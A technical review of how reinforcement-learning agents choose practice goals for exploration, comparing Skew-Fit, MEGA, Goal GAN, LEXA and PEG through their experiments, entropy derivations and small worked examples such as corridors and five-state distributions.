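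The experiment used α = −2.5, far outside the range in which the idealized version provably converges. With an exact density model, this exponent would concentrate the goals on the rarest states, as in the five-state example. It probably succeeded because the autoencoder's density estimates were too flat. If they understated differences in log density by 60%, an exponent of −2.5 would be exactly right. The exponent therefore needs tuning for each model, and its value alone doesn't determine how strongly Skew-Fit favors rare states.

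### Doors, pucks and lifted objects

The three image-based tasks came from the RIG researchers and used a simulated robot arm that received 48 by 48 pixel images. The arm had to open a door to a given angle of up to about 48 degrees, push a puck to a position within a 30 by 20 cm rectangle, or lift an object. None of the agents received goals or task rewards from outside during training. For testing, the researchers drew goals from the valid states. They sampled door and puck goals uniformly, and three quarters of the lifting goals had the object in the air.

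Pong and colleagues ran six seeds per method and found that Skew-Fit learned faster and ended closer to the goals than all the alternatives. They gave most of the other methods a RIG policy, because those methods had been designed for inputs other than images. They also ran the full version of DISCERN, and RIG on its own. They ran RIG without the advance training on uniform images that its simulated results had probably relied on, so both RIG and Skew-Fit learned only from the agent's own experience. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Skew-Fit beats RIG when good images are available.

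The pickup counts give the most direct evidence that goals drive the improvement. The rate at which the robot lifted the object during training kept rising with Skew-Fit, but with most of the other methods it hardly rose after the first 100,000 steps. The first few lifts had to happen by chance, but Skew-Fit then gave those rare images large weights and used them as goals, so the robot practiced lifting more often.

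Setting α = 0 turns off skewing and leaves the rest of the method unchanged, so a sweep over α isolates the effect of skewing. Pong and colleagues tried −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. Skewing halved the final distance to the goal on the pushing task, and −1 did better than 0 on all three tasks, though it wasn't always the best value. For the main results they used −1 for pushing and lifting and −0.5 for the door. They also varied the size of the latent space, the autoencoder's β and its training schedule from task to task, so the results are for a method tuned to each task. The method worked about equally well with two different reinforcement-learning algorithms.

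### The real door

Pong and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm to open a door to angles between 0 and 45 degrees, using camera images and no human-provided goals or task rewards. Each episode began with the arm and door where the previous one had left them. The researchers trained one agent with RIG and another with RIG plus Skew-Fit. Every seven and a half minutes of interaction, they gave each agent five goal images and judged by eye whether the final door angle matched.

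Standard RIG began to open the door only after five hours. The agent with Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and almost always succeeded after five and a half. The paper reports a final success rate of 95% for Skew-Fit. Each evaluation used five goals and could only yield multiples of 20%, so this figure must pool several evaluations or come from a separate test. To the researchers' knowledge, no robot had previously learned to open a door without a reward designed for the task. However, the comparison between the two methods rests on one training run each.

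### Skew-Fit as a baseline in 2025

Later tests by Castanet and colleagues were less favorable to Skew-Fit. They compared it with RIG and their own method, DRAG, in four mazes and a reaching task in which walls confine the robot arm. They measured the share of evenly spread test goals that each agent could reach, over 4 million steps and six runs per task. Skew-Fit often got past the bottleneck that stopped RIG, but its results varied too much for it to cover the space reliably. DRAG reached about 80% of the test goals on average.

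Their explanation starts from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the least favorable reweighting of its data, with a penalty on extreme weights. For an autoencoder, the least favorable weights emphasize the images it models worst. If log q(x) is an image's estimated log density and λ sets the strength of the penalty, the weights are proportional to

exp(−log q(x) / λ) = q(x)^(−1/λ).

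This is Skew-Fit's formula with α = −1/λ. Castanet and colleagues argue that Skew-Fit inherits a known weakness of this approach, which is that a small change in the model can shift the weights abruptly. Two nearly identical images may also receive very different weights. DRAG assigns the weights with a slowly trained neural network, so similar images tend to get similar weights. Drawing ten codes per density estimate instead of one did not help either method, which suggests that the problem was the abrupt weighting rather than noise in the estimates.

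They tuned Skew-Fit's exponent fairly, testing seven values from −100 to −0.1 and choosing −1. But they applied the skewing only to the autoencoder's training and drew goals from its prior, whereas Pong and colleagues had mostly drawn goals from the skewed buffer. They also rewarded the agent only when the latent code of its state was close to the goal's, and chose the shared parameters to suit RIG. They therefore observed the instability in only one version of Skew-Fit, though both versions use the weighting rule they blame for it.

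Nguyen and colleagues tested Skew-Fit and plain RIG on a pick-and-place task in their paper on a physics-informed variant of RIG. Skew-Fit ended about twice as far from the goal as plain RIG, according to the figure captions (0.25 against 0.13), whereas Pong and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Skew-Fit in lifting. Because some captions in Nguyen and colleagues' paper don't match its table, this is weak evidence against the earlier result, but Skew-Fit's advantage may well depend on the task and its settings.

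### Rare goals that are out of reach

Recent work still maximizes entropy, for instance *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites Skew-Fit. A more basic criticism is that a state can be rare because the agent cannot reach it. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) place Skew-Fit among the methods that judge goals by novelty and may therefore commit to unreachable ones. In their example, an agent starts each episode in one of two sealed rooms, one of which is used less often. The tiles in that room look novel, but the agent can never reach them when it starts in the other room.

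If 90% of episodes start in the first room, 90% also end there, regardless of the goals. The distribution of final rooms then has an entropy of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.69 for goals split evenly between the rooms. Skew-Fit's proof excludes this case by assuming that the visited states are at least as diverse as the goals.

Yang and colleagues tested an agent that chose the least-visited goal from a set of candidates, though they did not test Skew-Fit itself. The agent explored well in a task where the goals were always reachable and poorly elsewhere. In two grid worlds with unreachable areas, adding an estimate of reachability cut the share of impossible goals to about an eighth. Skew-Fit would probably suffer less than the novelty-only agent, because it samples from a broad distribution instead of always picking the rarest candidate. But its weights do not distinguish a state the agent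 has neglected from one it cannot reach from its current position.

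## Whether sampled goals stay within what the agent has seen

Skew-Fit weights only states that the agent has visited, and DISCERN's buffer holds only past observations, so an agent that practices such goals would seem to be limited to what it has already done. When Colas and colleagues introduced IMAGINE, they objected that earlier goal spaces, including those learned with generative models, restricted agents to goals "within the distribution of known effects". *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021) similarly describes exploration without a model of the environment as "limited to the replay buffer". The objection is largely right about any single goal, but this restriction keeps the agent from reaching new states only if a further premise holds, and in practice that premise is usually false.

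### From old goals to old states

The argument for anchoring, the claim that goals stay tied to past experience, has two premises:

1. The goal sampler draws its goals from a model of the states the agent has visited.
2. Reweighting this model cannot give any probability to a state that had none.

If both hold, every goal is a state the agent has visited. Skew-Fit's rule for resampling the collected states s₁, …, s_N shows why the second premise is true:

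p_skewed(s) = w(s) / Σ w(sₙ) if s is one of the collected states, and 0 otherwise.

A more negative skewing exponent gives rare states more probability of being sampled as goals, but states the agent has not collected have zero probability under any exponent. Reweighting can therefore raise the entropy of the goals only until they are spread evenly over the collected states. Raising it further requires collecting new states.

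So far the argument covers only what the agent aims at. To conclude that the agent never goes anywhere new, one has to add that an agent aiming only at old states ends up only in old states. Let V_t be the visited set after round t, G_t the goals it can set next, and N_t the new states it comes across while pursuing them. Then

G_t ⊆ V_t and V_{t+1} = V_t ∪ N_t.

The next round's goals come from V_{t+1}, so they can include states that were not in V_t. They stay within the original visited set only if N_t is empty in every round. Anchoring limits how far the goals can move in one round, but not over many rounds. The same is true of the convex hull of past goals, which grows whenever a new state falls outside it.

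### Stored goals and generated goals

When goals are stored observations, as in DISCERN, every sampled goal is something the agent has seen. This is also true in most of the published Skew-Fit experiments, where Pong and colleagues drew practice goals from the replay buffer.

With a generative model, anchoring is only approximate. RIG's fitted prior is a Gaussian, which gives every code a non-zero density, including codes that no visited state has produced. Most samples still fall near known codes, but a substantial share may not. Suppose the known codes are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each latent dimension. The fitted Gaussian then has a standard deviation of about 0.58 in each dimension, and about 8% of its samples fall outside the range in any one of them. Pong and colleagues used four dimensions for pushing and sixteen for doors and lifting. If the dimensions are independent, the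 chance that at least one coordinate falls outside the range is about 29% with four dimensions and 75% with sixteen. These figures are probably too high, because real codes usually cluster more near the middle. A code outside the known range may also decode to a familiar image, or to one that no state could produce.

Pong and colleagues sampled goals from the generative model in the pushing task and from states the agent had already seen in the other tasks. They report that both methods worked well, so restricting goals to seen states apparently did not hold the agent back much. This is not a controlled comparison, though, because each task used only one method.

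### How an agent ends up somewhere new

The most reliable source of new states is randomness in the agent's actions, which RIG and DISCERN both add. Pong and colleagues added no noise for Skew-Fit because its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, already trains a policy whose actions are partly random. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should spread its visits evenly over the states it already knows, because random actions will then take it beyond those states in many places.

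An agent can also miss its goal because its policy is still poor. A robot trying to set the door ajar may push too hard and leave it half open, even without added noise. The path to a familiar goal can also lead through unfamiliar states, especially when an attempt starts from an unusual position. Skew-Fit trains its model on every state the agent visits, so states along the way can become goals. But misses become rarer as the policy improves, so the agent eventually needs another source of new states.

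Generated goals can lead the agent beyond the states it has seen. If a decoded goal shows a door angle that the robot has never seen, reaching it takes the robot to a new state. Even an impossible goal can help when the reward depends on distance, as RIG's does, because the agent gets the most reward by coming as close as it can. If the reward is given only for success, an impossible goal gives the policy no signal to improve, although the agent may still reach new states by accident while trying.

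*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* proposes LEXA, a more deliberate approach. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change, and two policies, an explorer and an achiever. The explorer practices on trajectories imagined by the world model and earns a reward where an ensemble of predictors disagrees about what happens next. At intervals it acts in the real environment and adds what it finds to the replay buffer. The achiever learns to reach goals. The explorer doesn't need to return to a stored state, but the world model has learned from the same buffer, so its predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond past experience.

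### Adding a sixth state

The five-state example from the discussion of Skew-Fit shows how a small accident can become a regular goal. Suppose the agent now visits states A to E equally often, with a probability of 0.2 each. The entropy is at its maximum for five states, and further reweighting changes nothing. But when the agent aims for E, it slips into an unknown sixth state, F, 2% of the time. F then receives

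0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004

of all visits, or one in 250. With α = −1 and an accurate density model, Skew-Fit gives each of the six states an equal share of the next goals, so F's share rises from 0.4% to one sixth, about 42 times as much.

The slip alone raises the entropy from 1.609 to 1.629 nats. Reweighting then raises it to 1.792, the maximum for six states. Reweighting accounts for almost 90% of the increase, but the entropy would not have risen without the slip.

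The difference grows if F leads to further states. Suppose the agent also slips from F to G and from G to H 2% of the time, and the policy learns to return to each new state within one round. The table shows how often the agent reaches each state in the first round it can. Without reweighting, the agent samples goals in proportion to the previous round's visits.

| New state | Share of visits with reweighting | Attempts per visit | Share of visits without reweighting | Attempts per visit |
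|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.40% | 250 | 0.40% | 250 |
| G | 0.33% | 300 | 0.008% | 12,500 |
| H | 0.29% | 350 | 0.00016% | 625,000 |

Without reweighting, the shares rise only slowly in later rounds, as slips accumulate. Reweighting makes the agent regularly set out from each newly reached state.

Reweighting can make F a more frequent goal only if the collected data includes F. If 0.4% of attempts reach F, there is a 67% chance that a round of 100 attempts never does. At 1,000 attempts the chance falls to about 2%. How often F becomes a goal also depends on how the method stores goals. DISCERN has a 1-in-1,000 chance of considering each observation, so if F appears for only a single step in 0.4% of attempts, it becomes a goal about once in 250,000 attempts.

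The same pattern appeared in the lifting task, where the robot practiced lifting more often after it had picked up the object a few times by chance.

### Crossing four rooms with very little noise

Pong and colleagues tested the effect directly in a simulated world of four connected rooms. The agent is a point that starts each episode in a corner room and draws a goal from the generative model. A random error with a standard deviation of 0.06 units shifts the goal, and the agent moves to the valid position closest to the shifted goal. A typical error is about 0.5% of the width of the world, which measures 11 by 11 units. The paper's appendix instead gives a world of 20 by 20 units and an error of 0.0605, which would be about 0.3% of the width.

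The researchers retrained the model after every 1,000 episodes and ran the experiment with nine random seeds. They measured the entropy of the goals by dividing the world into an 11-by-11 grid. With α = 0, the goals stayed mostly near the start. With α = −1, the entropy rose steadily until the goals covered the rooms almost evenly.

The expansion comes from noise and reweighting together, since the noise was the same in both conditions and reweighting adds no positions by itself. By a rough calculation, if every goal were the agent's previous position, random errors would need about 34,000 successive episodes to carry the agent a typical distance of 11 units, because they often cancel out. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 goals in each round lie at the edge of the visited region. The largest outward error among those 100 would typically be about 0.15 units, so if each round places 100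 goals at the new edge, the agent covers 11 units in about 70 rounds. Reweighting lets outward errors accumulate by sampling goals at the edge often, even though most visits are near the start.

This was an easy test for the policy because the agent goes straight to its goal without having to learn how to get there. Even a goal inside a wall takes it to a valid position nearby. Generated goals beyond the visited region may also have contributed to the expansion, since the agent could jump to them in a single episode. Pong and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of the noise. The experiment therefore shows that skewed goals can spread through a space of unknown shape, but it does not show that stored goals and small errors would have been enough on their own.

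### Goals outside the hull of known outcomes

Péré and colleagues argue that goals can expand the range of outcomes an agent reaches even if the agent chooses them at random and many are impossible. A random goal often falls outside the convex hull of the outcomes the agent has produced. The agent then repeats, with some noise, the trial whose outcome came closest to the goal, and that outcome is likely to be near the edge of the hull. Some of the variations land outside the hull and expand it, without the agent having to measure how novel an outcome is.

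Suppose a robot has pushed a ball to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 along a line and can push it no further than 0.6. If it samples goals uniformly between 0 and 1, the trial that reached 0.3 is the closest match for every goal above 0.25, so the robot repeats that trial with noise in 75% of attempts. If it sampled only from the known range, 0 to 0.3, it would repeat that trial one time in six. Once a variation reaches 0.4, that variation becomes the closest match for every goal above 0.35, and this continues until the ball reaches 0.6. After that, goals beyond 0.6 only make the robot repeat the trial that reached the limit, which is why Péré and colleagues expect outcomes to pile up near the boundary.

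They explain the advantage of ten latent dimensions over two the same way. A ball that just fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills only about 0.25% of it, so almost all the goals in the cube are unreachable. But this comparison exaggerates the effect, because images of an object that moves in two dimensions have codes on a two-dimensional surface, even in a ten-dimensional space, and the density estimate places most goals near that surface.

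The hull argument avoids anchoring partly because the agent took its goals from scenes it had watched, which extended beyond the arm's reach. An agent that draws goals only from its own outcomes lacks these distant targets. The argument also assumes that the agent looks up the nearest stored trial. A single goal-conditioned policy doesn't do this and may respond to an unfamiliar goal with movements that have little to do with the nearest known outcome.

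### Gaps that noise cannot cross

Expansion stalls if the next new state is too far from any state the agent can aim for. In the example with states F, G and H, the agent got from E to H through three small slips, and it could practice reaching F and G in between. If F and G were moments in the middle of a jump, where the agent cannot stop, it would have to make all three slips in one attempt. That would happen about once in 625,000 attempts, whereas the agent needs about 900 attempts in total when it can take the steps one at a time. Each additional slip would make success 50 times rarer.

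Pitis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a box. The agent used hindsight relabeling and random actions, and pursued the heights the task required. When the required height was increased, the agent could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. Hindsight relabeling did not solve this because it supplies only heights the agent has already reached.

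They also tested a method that gives rare goals more weight in training but does not change which goals the agent practices. Combined with hindsight relabeling, it had some success at lifting a box at least 20 cm, probably because the policy generalized from lower heights. It did not help in a maze where the goal was much further from the start. This comes close to testing reweighting without any effect on exploration, and it supports the distinction between using known states better and finding new ones.

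Expansion can also slow down without stopping. Suppose an agent samples goals evenly from n states in a row, and only the last state leads to a new one, through a slip that happens 2% of the time. The agent then needs about n/0.02 attempts to find the next state, so growing from five states to 100 would take about 247,000 attempts. Pitis and colleagues tested two such forms of sampling in the maze. One agent drew stored goals in proportion to past visits, and the other drew them almost evenly from everything it had reached, as DISCERN and Skew-Fit aim to do. Neither solved the maze within a million steps. The second agent's goals did spread outward, but most still lay in the interior. An agent that chose rarely reached goals got to the far corner in about 2,000 episodes. Its goals were also stored states, so anchoring cannot explain why the others failed.

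A new state is of little use if the agent cannot return to it. *OPINE-World* (2026) points out this weakness in a 2025 system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. That system looks for untried actions and retraces recorded moves to reach the screens where they are available, so its exploration depends on those screens "remaining recoverable". If the agent has used up a key or closed a one-way door, a promising screen may stay in memory but be out of reach until the environment resets. A learned policy has much the same problem when it reaches a state by luck and cannot do so again. Skewing may select that state as a goal many times, but the agent does not get back to it and so cannot explore further from there.

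### Why Skew-Fit's proof does not settle the question

Skew-Fit's convergence proof assumes unlimited samples and full support, meaning that every valid state has a nonzero probability. Even the rarest valid state therefore appears in the first round, and later rounds only even out the proportions. The proof does not show that the agent will find new states.

Suppose the agent visits states A to E equally often and never reaches the sixth state, F. Reweighting leaves this distribution unchanged, with an entropy of ln 5, although the maximum for six states is ln 6. The lemma requires a gain in entropy, which can happen here only if something other than reweighting brings the agent to F. The condition on the entropy of the visited states does not guarantee that the agent will reach F, because the condition is already met when the visited states have the same entropy as the goals.

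Pong and colleagues suggest occasional random actions as a source of full support, but a state can be in the support and still be too unlikely for any experiment to reach. Suppose a policy chooses uniformly among ten actions 10% of the time. If reaching a new state takes ten specific actions in a row that the policy would never choose itself, the probability of taking them all is 1 in 10²⁰.

Skew-Fit's proof covers agents that do not know which states are valid, but not knowing that a state is valid is different from having no chance of visiting it. A robot using Skew-Fit needs no list of valid door angles, but it has to move the door to a new angle, or generate that angle as a goal and reach it, before skewing can make the angle more common.

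## Choosing goals at the edge of the visited set

An agent that spreads its goals evenly over everything it has reached spends most of its time in states it already knows well. In 2020, Pitis and colleagues proposed choosing goals at the frontier, the rarely visited states that border unseen ones. Their method, MEGA (maximum entropy goal achievement), still selects only goals that the agent has achieved before, so any advantage over sampling evenly from the same goals must come from which ones it selects.

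### Uniform and edge goals in a corridor

Suppose an agent starts every episode at one end of a corridor and can reach any cell it has already visited. It reaches a new cell only when its goal is the farthest visited cell, and then only 10% of the time. A sampler that always picks the farthest cell needs 10 episodes on average to reach a new one, while a sampler that picks uniformly among n visited cells needs 10n, so each new cell takes longer than the one before.

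| Growth of the visited set | Episodes with uniform goals | Episodes with edge goals |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 20 cells | 1,800 | 150 |
| From 5 to 50 cells | 12,150 | 450 |
| From 5 to 100 cells | 49,400 | 950 |

The number of goals needed to explore a corridor grows roughly with the square of its length when goals are sampled uniformly, and in proportion to its length when they are chosen at the edge. A corridor is an extreme case because only one of 100 visited cells lies at the edge. If the agent had visited a 10-by-10 square on an open floor, 36 of the 100 cells would lie on the boundary, and uniform sampling would pick one of them about a third of the time.

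The example also assumes that the agent reliably gets to the edge. If it had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would complete the 99 steps to the hundredth cell only 37% of the time. A method that picks distant goals therefore needs a way to judge whether the agent can reach them.

### The entropy of everything achieved so far

MEGA maximizes the entropy of the achieved-goal distribution p, which covers every goal the agent has reached since training began, whether or not it was aiming at it. Pitis and colleagues arrive at this objective from the goals that a user will eventually request, which follow a distribution u. An off-policy agent can relabel any experience with any goal, so the goals it pursued matter only through the data they produced. The agent should therefore make p resemble u, which means reducing

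D(u ‖ p) = Σ u(g) log (u(g) / p(g)).

If u includes even one goal that the agent has never achieved, this divergence is infinite and can't be used to choose what to try next. Pitis and colleagues argue that an agent that doesn't know which direction leads to the user's goals should expand in every direction, as a breadth-first search does. They therefore begin by maximizing the entropy H(p).

Skew-Fit and DISCERN's diverse rule also aim for broad coverage, but they try to make the practice goals uniform. To make its whole history of visits uniform, an agent should instead favor the states it has visited least. Suppose it has visited the five states from the Skew-Fit example 600, 250, 100, 40 and 10 times. If it spreads the next 1,000 visits evenly, the entropy of its whole history rises from 1.06 to 1.48 nats. If it always goes to the least-visited state, the entropy rises to 1.58, close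 to the maximum of 1.61.

### Which goal adds the most entropy

Let q(g′ | g) be the probability that the agent achieves g′ when it aims for g, and suppose that its memory holds M achieved goals. Pitis and colleagues prove that the goal with the highest expected entropy after one more entry is the one that maximizes the expected value of

ΔH(g′) = p log p − (p + 1/M) log (p + 1/M),

where p stands for p(g′). With the 1,000 visits above, ΔH is about −0.0005 for the most common state and 0.0036 for the rarest. For a state that the agent has never seen, it is 0.0069, almost twice the value for the rarest known state.

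As the memory grows, M · ΔH approaches −1 − log p(g′) for any goal with non-zero probability. The best goal is then the one that maximizes

−Σ q(g′ | g) log p(g′) = D(q ‖ p) + H(q).

Pitis and colleagues interpret the right-hand side as a preference for outcomes that are diverse and differ from past experience. Calling it a preference for diversity is misleading, because D(q ‖ p) contains −H(q), so the two entropies cancel and the formula rewards outcomes only for being rare. In the five-state example, a goal that always leads to the rarest state scores 4.6 nats, and one that leads equally often to the two rarest states scores 3.9.

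The result holds for a finite set of goals when the agent looks only one step ahead and chooses only among goals in its memory. Extending it to continuous goals requires a density that is non-zero everywhere. The agent would also have to know q, which changes as the policy learns. Pitis and colleagues avoid the need to know q by assuming that the agent always achieves exactly the goal it aims for. The best choice is then the stored goal with the lowest p(g), which gives the minimum-density rule.

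If that assumption were exactly true, exploration would end, because an agent that always stops exactly at a stored goal never finds a new one. The rule relies on the assumption being slightly wrong, so that noise near a rare goal carries the agent past that goal.

Pitis and colleagues tested the approximation on a line of 101 positions, starting from the middle. The agent ended at its goal 40% of the time and otherwise one or two positions away. Over 50 runs, the minimum-density rule raised entropy almost as fast as an oracle with access to q, and much faster than sampling evenly or in proportion to past visits. The oracle extended the visited range steadily, while the minimum-density rule sometimes stopped extending it and evened out visits to the interior. An edge position may no longer be the least visited once the agent has tried it several times without getting further. The 950 episodes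 in the corridor are therefore what a perfect edge sampler would need, and the minimum-density rule may need more.

### Filtering goals and shifting to the user's

MEGA estimates density by placing a small Gaussian bump on each of 10,000 stored goals. It draws 100 candidates at random from the memory, discards those that look unreachable and picks the one with the lowest density as the agent's goal. Because the draw is random, MEGA often passes over the rarest goals in the memory. A goal that makes up 0.1% of the memory is among the 100 candidates only about one time in ten.

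The filter admits only goals whose value, as estimated by the agent's own value function, is above a cutoff. In these tasks the reward is −1 for each step until the agent achieves the goal, so a goal's value is roughly minus the number of steps needed to reach it. The cutoff starts at −3, which limits goals to those within about three steps. It drops by 1, admitting more distant goals, when the agent has achieved more than 70% of its goals over the last ten episodes, and rises by 1 when it has achieved fewer than 30%.

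MEGA also raises the probability of a random action by ten percentage points each time the agent reaches its goal within an episode. When Pitis and colleagues removed these features one at a time, they found that the extra randomness was important in a maze and sometimes determined whether the agent learned to stack blocks at all. The reachability filter slightly slowed learning in the maze but sometimes prevented performance from collapsing in the stacking task.

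A second version, OMEGA, shifts to the user's goals as they come within reach. In each episode it chooses one of them with probability

α = 1 / max(b + D(u ‖ p), 1),

with b set to −3, and otherwise chooses a goal as MEGA does. While the divergence is infinite, α is zero. At 10 nats it is one seventh, at 5 nats one half, and at 4 nats or less the agent practices only what the user wants. OMEGA therefore needs to know the user's goals during training, whereas MEGA does not.

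### Mazes, lifted boxes and stacked blocks

The experiments of Pitis and colleagues isolate the effect of goal choice better than most comparisons in this field. Their stand-in for Skew-Fit used the same learning algorithm, memory, 100 candidates and density estimates as MEGA. It differed only in choosing among the candidates at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to density (a skewing exponent of −1). It omitted Skew-Fit's autoencoder because the agents observed positions instead of images.

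The first task was to cross the maze where spreading goals evenly over past states had failed. The agent, a point in a 10-by-10 space, cannot see the walls. MEGA and OMEGA solved it almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, which had needed about 7.5 million steps. In the second task, a four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped hallway. Besides MEGA and OMEGA, only a sampler that preferred goals of intermediate difficulty solved it.

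The other two tasks required a robot arm to lift a box at least 20 cm and to stack two blocks. Pitis and colleagues report that MEGA and OMEGA learned both tasks faster than the alternatives, and that the arm learned to stack without demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks. The paper gives the number of runs per method in the main comparison as three in one place and five in another.

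An agent's success at its own goals was a poor measure of progress. In the stacking task, an agent that sampled stored goals in proportion to past visits achieved close to 100% of them because it kept setting easy ones, while MEGA achieved only about half of its goals. Some of MEGA's failures were wasted effort, however, because the table had no walls and blocks that fell off it produced rare goals that the agent could hardly achieve again. MEGA's stacking performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps as it pursued such goals. OMEGA remained stable because it had moved on to stacking. The novelty-only agent of Yang and colleagues had similar trouble with unreachable goals, and MEGA's filter did not entirely prevent this problem.

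Pitis and colleagues supplied MEGA's goal spaces instead of having the agent learn them. They used two coordinates for each maze, three for the box and six for the two blocks, and they suspect that these well-chosen coordinates were a major reason for the method's success. The experiments support edge goals as a way to explore a suitable goal space, but they do not test whether edge goals also work in a goal space learned from images.

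### Difficulty instead of rarity

A goal can also lie at the edge of what an agent can do, which may differ from the edge of where it has been. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018) introduced Goal GAN, a method for finding goals that the current policy achieves between 10% and 90% of the time. The agent has little left to learn from easier goals and almost never receives a reward for harder ones.

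After each round of practice, Goal GAN estimates the success rate for every goal it tried and labels each goal suitable or unsuitable. It then trains two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to recognize suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. Unsuitable goals serve as negative examples, which helps when there are few suitable ones. The next round mixes newly generated goals with old ones so that the policy does not forget earlier skills.

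In the corridor, Goal GAN would aim one cell further than MEGA. Every visited cell is too easy, because the agent always reaches it. The next cell would just qualify as a goal if the agent reached it in 10% of attempts. The method assumes that training on some goals enables the policy to reach nearby ones at least occasionally.

Selecting goals by rarity and selecting them by difficulty can also give different results. A side room that is easy to reach but rarely visited is a good goal for MEGA but too easy for Goal GAN. If a robot balances a pole in half its attempts, Goal GAN would keep setting that goal, whereas MEGA might pass over it because the balanced pole is already a common outcome.

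Pitis and colleagues adapted the difficulty rule to their own setup by choosing the stored goal whose predicted success rate was closest to 50%. The agent explored far in a few directions and ignored easier goals that could have revealed other routes. The adapted rule worked about as well as MEGA in the U-shaped hallway, which has one route and no dead ends, but failed in the point maze.

Pitis and colleagues also report that the best result in the Goal GAN paper covered 71% of a smaller ant maze after about 175 million steps. MEGA learned that maze more than 1,000 times faster, but so did an agent with ordinary hindsight relabeling. Pitis and colleagues attribute the speedup mainly to off-policy learning and relabeling, so the comparison provides little evidence about which goals are better.

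### Exploring where predictions disagree

LEXA, the 2021 method from *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* that trains an explorer and an achiever, gives its explorer no goal at all. The explorer's reward for finding states on which predictions disagree comes from K small networks that each predict the next state of the world model:

r(s) = (1/N) Σₙ Varₖ[fₖ(s)ₙ],

where fₖ(s)ₙ is network k's prediction for dimension n of the N-dimensional state. The networks start with different random weights. They come to agree on transitions they have seen often, and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones. If three networks predict 0.2 for a dimension, it contributes nothing to the reward. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their variance is about 0.11.

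The explorer runs in half the episodes and, unlike MEGA, doesn't have to return to a stored goal first. In the other half, the achiever tries to reach an image drawn at random from the replay buffer. Its goals are therefore still limited to images the agent has already seen, and the explorer supplies the new ones.

The 2021 experiments used image goals in four simulated settings. The table gives the percentage of test goals each agent achieved. One version of LEXA rewards the achiever for similarity to the goal in the latent space, and the other rewards it for being few time steps from the goal.

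| Setting | Skew-Fit | LEXA, latent similarity | LEXA, time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with several objects | 0.2 | 6.0 | 37.5 |
| Two blocks and two bins | 15.8 | 45.8 | 69.4 |
| Poses of a four-legged robot | 5.5 | 56.1 | 31.4 |
| Poses of a two-legged robot | 0.01 | 73.1 | 36.7 |

On two of Skew-Fit's original tasks, LEXA reached a lower final distance than Skew-Fit, 2.3 cm against 4.9 cm for pushing and 1.4 cm against 1.8 cm for lifting. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of exploration, because Skew-Fit ran in its original form, without a world model. Changing only the reward altered LEXA's kitchen result sixfold. A test on the block-and-bin tasks gives better evidence for LEXA's explorer, because the agent failed to discover the more complex tasks without it. The explorer was not enough on its own, since two other methods performed poorly even with it.

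### Goals as commands rather than destinations

The best goal for exploration may be one that the agent will never achieve. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, introduced PEG, which treats a goal as a command and judges it by where the policy will end up and what it could discover from there. Each episode has two halves. The goal-conditioned policy pursues g until time T, and then an explorer like LEXA's takes over. PEG chooses the goal that maximizes

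E[V(s_T) | g],

where s_T is the state at the end of the first half and V estimates the explorer's future reward from that state.

Suppose a maze has a rarely visited dead end and a junction that leads to unexplored rooms. PEG considers three commands:

| Command | What the policy would do | Expected exploration value |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the dead end | Arrives every time, at a place worth 1 | 1.0 |
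| Go to the junction | Arrives 80% of the time, at a place worth 5, and otherwise stops at a place worth 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Go to a point inside a wall beyond the junction | Passes the junction and stops at the wall, at a place worth 6 | 6.0 |

MEGA would choose the dead end if it were the least-visited candidate. PEG would choose the impossible point, because trying to reach it takes the agent to the best place to explore from. PEG therefore needs no separate filter for unreachable goals. Pitis and colleagues had tried a simpler version of the same idea, estimating q from past attempts instead of assuming that the agent reaches its goal. That version learned the point maze in slightly fewer steps but took three times as long to run.

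PEG starts by sampling goals uniformly from the whole goal space. It uses the world model to simulate the policy pursuing each goal, scores the final state, and draws new candidates around an average weighted toward high-scoring goals. Hu and colleagues used up to 2,000 candidates and five rounds.

"Planning Goals for Exploration" compared PEG with MEGA and Skew-Fit-style sampling on four tasks, with ten runs per method. All three used the same world model, explorer and division of the episode, so the comparison tests how they choose goals. PEG did best on every task. Halfway through training in an extended version of the ant maze, it had collected about 68,000 states from the farthest area, against about 3,000 for MEGA. It succeeded at stacking three blocks about 30% of the time, while the others stayed near zero. As PEG began to master three-block stacks, it became slightly worse at lifting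 one block and stacking two, perhaps because one network of fixed size had to learn all these skills.

The result also suggests that MEGA depends heavily on its goal space. Pitis and colleagues described the ant's goals with two coordinates, while Hu and colleagues used all 29 numbers in its state, including joint angles and velocities. Density is harder to estimate in 29 dimensions, and a rare combination of joint angles can occur far from unexplored ground.

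Hu and colleagues also ran an agent that used only the explorer and never set a goal. On a walking task, it did better than the agents that chose goals with MEGA and Skew-Fit. A poorly chosen goal can therefore slow exploration, because the agent spends half the episode getting to a place from which it discovers little.

### Goals outside the replay buffer

PEG's goals often lie outside the replay buffer. In the ant maze, PEG repeatedly chose goals near the far wall, beyond the states the agent had seen. About a fifth of the way through training, it also chose some goals inside a wall, but it stopped choosing these as the policy and world model improved. The first premise of the anchoring argument, that goals come from a model of visited states, therefore does not hold for PEG. Experience still constrains the choice indirectly, because the world model used to score the goals is trained only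 on past transitions.

It is less clear how much the freedom to leave the buffer contributes. Hu and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- When PEG started its search from stored states instead of random points, its performance hardly changed. Later rounds of the search could still leave the buffer.
- When it simply picked the highest-scoring stored state, it performed worse. This variant also lacked the search, so the loss may not come from the restriction alone.
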